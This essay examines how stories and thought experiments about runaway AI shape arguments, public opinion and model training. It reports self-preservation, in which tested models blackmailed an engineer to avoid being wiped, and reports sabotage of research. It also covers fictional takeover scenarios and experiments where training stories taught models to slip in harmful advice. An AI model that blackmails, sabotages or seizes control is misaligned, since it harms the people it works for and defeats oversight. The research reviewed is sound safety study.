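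Late attempts to stop the system fail because it is by then in too many places, or controls the people who would have to act. In Gwern's story, a national laboratory has a powerful AI, LevAIthan, which its builders have made safe by routing its reasoning through people and through small models that people can check. LevAIthan identifies the danger and tells its overseers to push the big red button. They don't have the authority to push it, so they rerun the whole analysis to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy destroys the laboratory with hacked drones before they finish. The human checks that made LevAIthan trustworthy also made it slow, which is another case of Wiener's problem of speed. The internet shutdown comes three days later and mostly removes the companies that obey the rules.

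"With Folded Hands" is the only one of the five works in which stopping the optimiser late would have restored most of what people had lost. If Sledge's beam had worked, Underhill could have gone back to selling robots. In "Friendship is Optimal", switching off the machine at the end would have killed everyone in it.

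## How stories and thought experiments affect the argument

The runaway machines in these stories are imaginary, so reading about one adds no observation of how AI behaves. But an imagined case can still settle some questions. For example, a coherent description of a highly intelligent being with a worthless aim is enough to refute the claim that such a being is impossible. The paperclip maximiser supports the orthogonality thesis in this way.

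A story about a superintelligence that irreversibly reshapes the world to suit a proxy objective doesn't show how common such superintelligences would be. A writer could just as coherently describe one that loves gardening and leaves everyone else alone.

A critical talk from 2016, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, describes an imagined catastrophe that people were able to assess by calculation. In 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether burning nitrogen could sustain the reaction, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has an equally good theory of which goals training produces, so neither the people who fear a paperclip maximiser nor their critics can do a comparable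 calculation.

Bostrom's choice of paperclips makes it easier to see that a machine could be brilliant at pursuing something worthless. If the machine's goal had been to cure cancer and it had experimented on everyone alive, some readers would think that it meant well and got carried away, and a few might wonder whether it had judged the trade-off better than they could. Nobody feels that way about paperclips, but they also make the forecast harder to believe, because nobody would want to build such a machine. Elon Musk's version, an AI that picks strawberries, partly avoids this problem because farmers would buy one. Readers may then conclude that the danger lies in careless instructions, which fits only one of the two readings of the paperclip example.

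### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against drawing conclusions from stories, long before he and Soares wrote about Sable. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treat the films as precedents, even though they don't believe they are prophecies. For example, they object that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if that were a historical event.

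Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that brain implants wouldn't make people much more intelligent, and cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that this character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

One problem with stories is that the writer has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several or admit to not knowing. Yudkowsky parodies a more honest story, in which the hero boards an alien spacecraft and has a 30% probability of carrying a titanium sword, 20% a crowbar and 45% a black discus.

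Storytellers also favour entertaining endings. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that humanity suddenly going extinct may be far more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but films don't show it because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Films may therefore make people expect a long war that they could win.

A story also affects which possibilities people discuss. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely futures. Finding the right one requires halving the list ten times, and eight of those halvings are needed just to narrow it to four. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped those eight without evidence, and has no reason to think that *The Matrix* is among the last four.

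The warning also applies to the paperclip maximiser. Anyone who says that AI will resist being switched off because the paperclip maximiser did is using fiction as evidence. The reasoning about expected utility has to support the claim on its own.

A danger isn't less likely because it sounds like a film, so the resemblance is no reason to dismiss it. In ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the cybersecurity researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade calls the arguments "sci-fi" and says they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He may be right about their appeal, but that doesn't make the danger less likely.

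### Detail and probability

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because the detailed version can happen only if the plain version does. People often judge the detailed version more probable anyway, since it is easier to picture. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with a detailed example from "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. This scenario is much more vivid than "AI might kill everyone", but it has to be less probable.

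The chances of the steps in a plot multiply, as with the six pieces of luck in Gwern's story. If a plot has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has about a 33% chance.

The usual reply is that many routes may lead to the same outcome. Consensus-1, for example, could have chosen another weapon. If there were four independent routes, each with a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.67⁴, or about 80%.

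But the routes are unlikely to be independent. Most plots about a runaway optimiser require the AI to acquire a dangerous goal and people to miss this until it is too late. Suppose all four routes share these two steps and differ only in the other three. There is a 64% chance that both shared steps happen. If they do, each route has a 51% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. The overall chance is then about 60%, and adding more routes could not raise it above 64%. A story about a fifth route therefore gives someone who doubts the shared steps little reason to change their mind.

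A reader can also reject almost every detail of "AI 2027" and still fear the outcome without contradiction. Pinker reports that Scott Alexander, one of its authors, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. That estimate covers every route to extinction, so it could stay about the same even if the story's route, a dozen weapons and a chemical spray, had almost no chance of happening. Pinker also reports that the year in the title was the single year the authors thought most likely when they published the forecast, but that their median estimates were later. A year can be the most likely one with only a 15% chance, if every other year has less.

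Details can also put readers off. Pinker titled the opening section of his essay "Really? Really?", and a sceptic can find something to doubt in every sentence about Consensus-1. But if a writer leaves the details out, some readers won't see how software could hurt anyone. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, has run into this problem. ABC News quotes him as writing that he needs to explain better how AI would end humanity, but that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey".

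### What the stories reveal about their authors

In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Erik J. Larson holds that we learn less about AI from thought experiments like Bostrom's than about our own intuitions and fears. He places them in a long tradition that includes Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine as large as a mill. A visitor inside would find only parts pushing against other parts, and nothing to explain a perception. Three centuries later, philosophers still disagree about what the example proves.

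Another of Larson's examples was easier to settle. Newton saw an apple fall and asked whether the same force was pulling on the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple. If the force weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should fall about 1/3,600 as far as the apple in one second, or 1.4 millimetres instead of 4.9 metres, and its orbit shows that it does.

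The paperclip story has something in common with both. Larson is right that it works on our intuitions, because its main purpose is to overturn the intuition that a very clever machine would also be wise. But it also suggests that AI systems will exploit proxies and take resources they shouldn't, which researchers can test on real systems. The origin of the idea matters as little to those questions as the apple does to Newton's theory of gravity.

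In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argues that people who fear a superintelligence are really describing capitalism. He discusses Elon Musk's hypothetical strawberry-picking AI, which destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang observes that technology start-ups already pursue one goal obsessively and try to grow exponentially until they have no competitors. He thinks their founders assume that a superintelligence would stop at nothing because they would stop at nothing themselves, and so have created "a devil in their own image". In his view, the strawberry picker lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He says corporate leaders have this ability, but markets don't reward them for using it.

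Rhizome's review of *Universal Paperclips* calls Bostrom's thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation". The number on the screen in the game counts paperclips instead of money, but players still just try to increase it. The reviewer complains that Bostrom criticises the race to build AI without examining the economic system that produced it.

Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance is no evidence against a danger. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but this doesn't mean that fusion power plants are impossible. He thinks companies and AI systems resemble each other because both are non-human optimisers. Facebook's employees know that people value seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Alexander adds that the theory started with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and reached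 Silicon Valley later, so technology founders can't have invented it by projecting their own habits.

This is a good answer to anyone who uses the comparison to argue that AI is safe. Several commenters thought it missed Chiang's point, which was about the harm capitalism does. One of them added that companies that exist to make money are the most likely to build a very powerful AI, so worrying about their incentives is part of worrying about AI.

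Chiang denies that fears of superintelligence reflect a real threat. He argues that a superintelligence could take almost any form, such as a kind genie or a mathematician who thinks only about theorems. A commenter answered that if it could take a billion forms, it would be strange for most of them to be safe. Neither can count the possible forms, so both are judging likelihood by what they can imagine.

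Chiang's most useful remark is that technologists can't conceive of moderation as a virtue. The strawberry-picking AI covers the Earth with strawberry fields only because more strawberries always count as better. People whose companies have to keep growing may find this assumption so natural that they never question it.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball accuses the AI industry of setting the terms of the debate, partly by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines. This is hard to reconcile with the fact, which he also notes, that Bostrom and Stephen Hawking gave the same warnings years ago while working at universities. He is more convincing when he complains that journalists now trust such predictions because the people making them also build the technology. Building a system teaches someone useful things about how it behaves today, but much less about what a far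 more powerful one would do.

### Effects on the public

Some critics think that stories about the end of the world distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with a total of 10,800 participants, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated AI's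 ability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones.

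One result does fit the critics' claim. In the second experiment, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests (adjusted *P* = 0.051). The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, so the result may well have been due to chance.

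The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. They don't show how ministers divide their time, or how foundations divide their budgets, between different risks. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't compare a story with a plain statement of the same risk, so their results can't show how much the storytelling matters.

Extinction may not be a very effective subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for communications and policy organisations, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in the story. They report that concern about AI rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. That doesn't make these the greatest dangers. An academic interviewed in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* points out that the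 wonderful stories in books like Bostrom's make one danger easy to talk about, but the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

Researchers sometimes design experiments with an audience in mind. In one well-known test, an AI model working for a fictional organisation reads in its emails that an engineer is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Many models tried to blackmail him. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted in Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. The models' behaviour was real, but the scenario the researchers wrote seems to have influenced it.

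### Effects on the models

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think that Claude took the blackmail test for the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They suspect that this expectation came from science fiction. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

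Stories about misaligned AI may have helped to cause some of the behaviour they warn about. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment and credit it to Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorem. They tested it by training four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on nearly the same text. For one model, they removed most of the text about AI. For two others, they added invented news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other.

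The models then answered thousands of questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. Tice and colleagues had written documents to match only some of the questions. In one question, based on "AI 2027", the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own.

| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
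|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the models trained on ordinary text and on extra bad examples hardly preferred either answer to the matched questions. The bad examples made no difference to the other questions. After all the models were trained further to be helpful and safe, the model trained on extra bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training a model on many examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove later.

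A model may also learn from stories that contain no AI. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by slipping harmful advice into the conversation. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. When all 6,000 stories were harmless, the model gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with insults.

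The researchers also found that models copy characters who resemble them. They trained a model on stories in which helpful people start talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive people start talking about crows. In ordinary conversations, the model talked mostly about bees. This suggests that a story about a polite assistant who turns on its employer could influence a chatbot more than a story about a machine that cares only for paperclips, though the experiments used only human characters.

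Developers can use the same effect to improve a model. Kutasov and colleagues had a language model write stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. Training on these stories and on documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and they don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating, which is the failure the argument about proxies is mainly about.

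Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that when researchers trained a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about bad AI, the harm mostly disappeared once the model had also learned to reason at length. In more realistic tests of conversations and of work as an agent, training on the documents about good AI produced much the same scores as training on those about bad AI. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude directly on situations much like the blackmail test reduced its misbehaviour on that test but not on separate automated audits.

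Unlike a paperclip maximiser, a model that blackmails an engineer because blackmail seems to fit the scene may have no goal that lasts beyond the scene, and a change of name or setting may be enough to stop it. If it had real power, it could still do a great deal of damage before the scene ended.

None of this gives writers much reason to stop describing how AI could go wrong. Adding examples of AI behaving well helped Tice and colleagues' models far more than removing most of the text about AI did. Many of those examples show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so writing them requires describing the harm.
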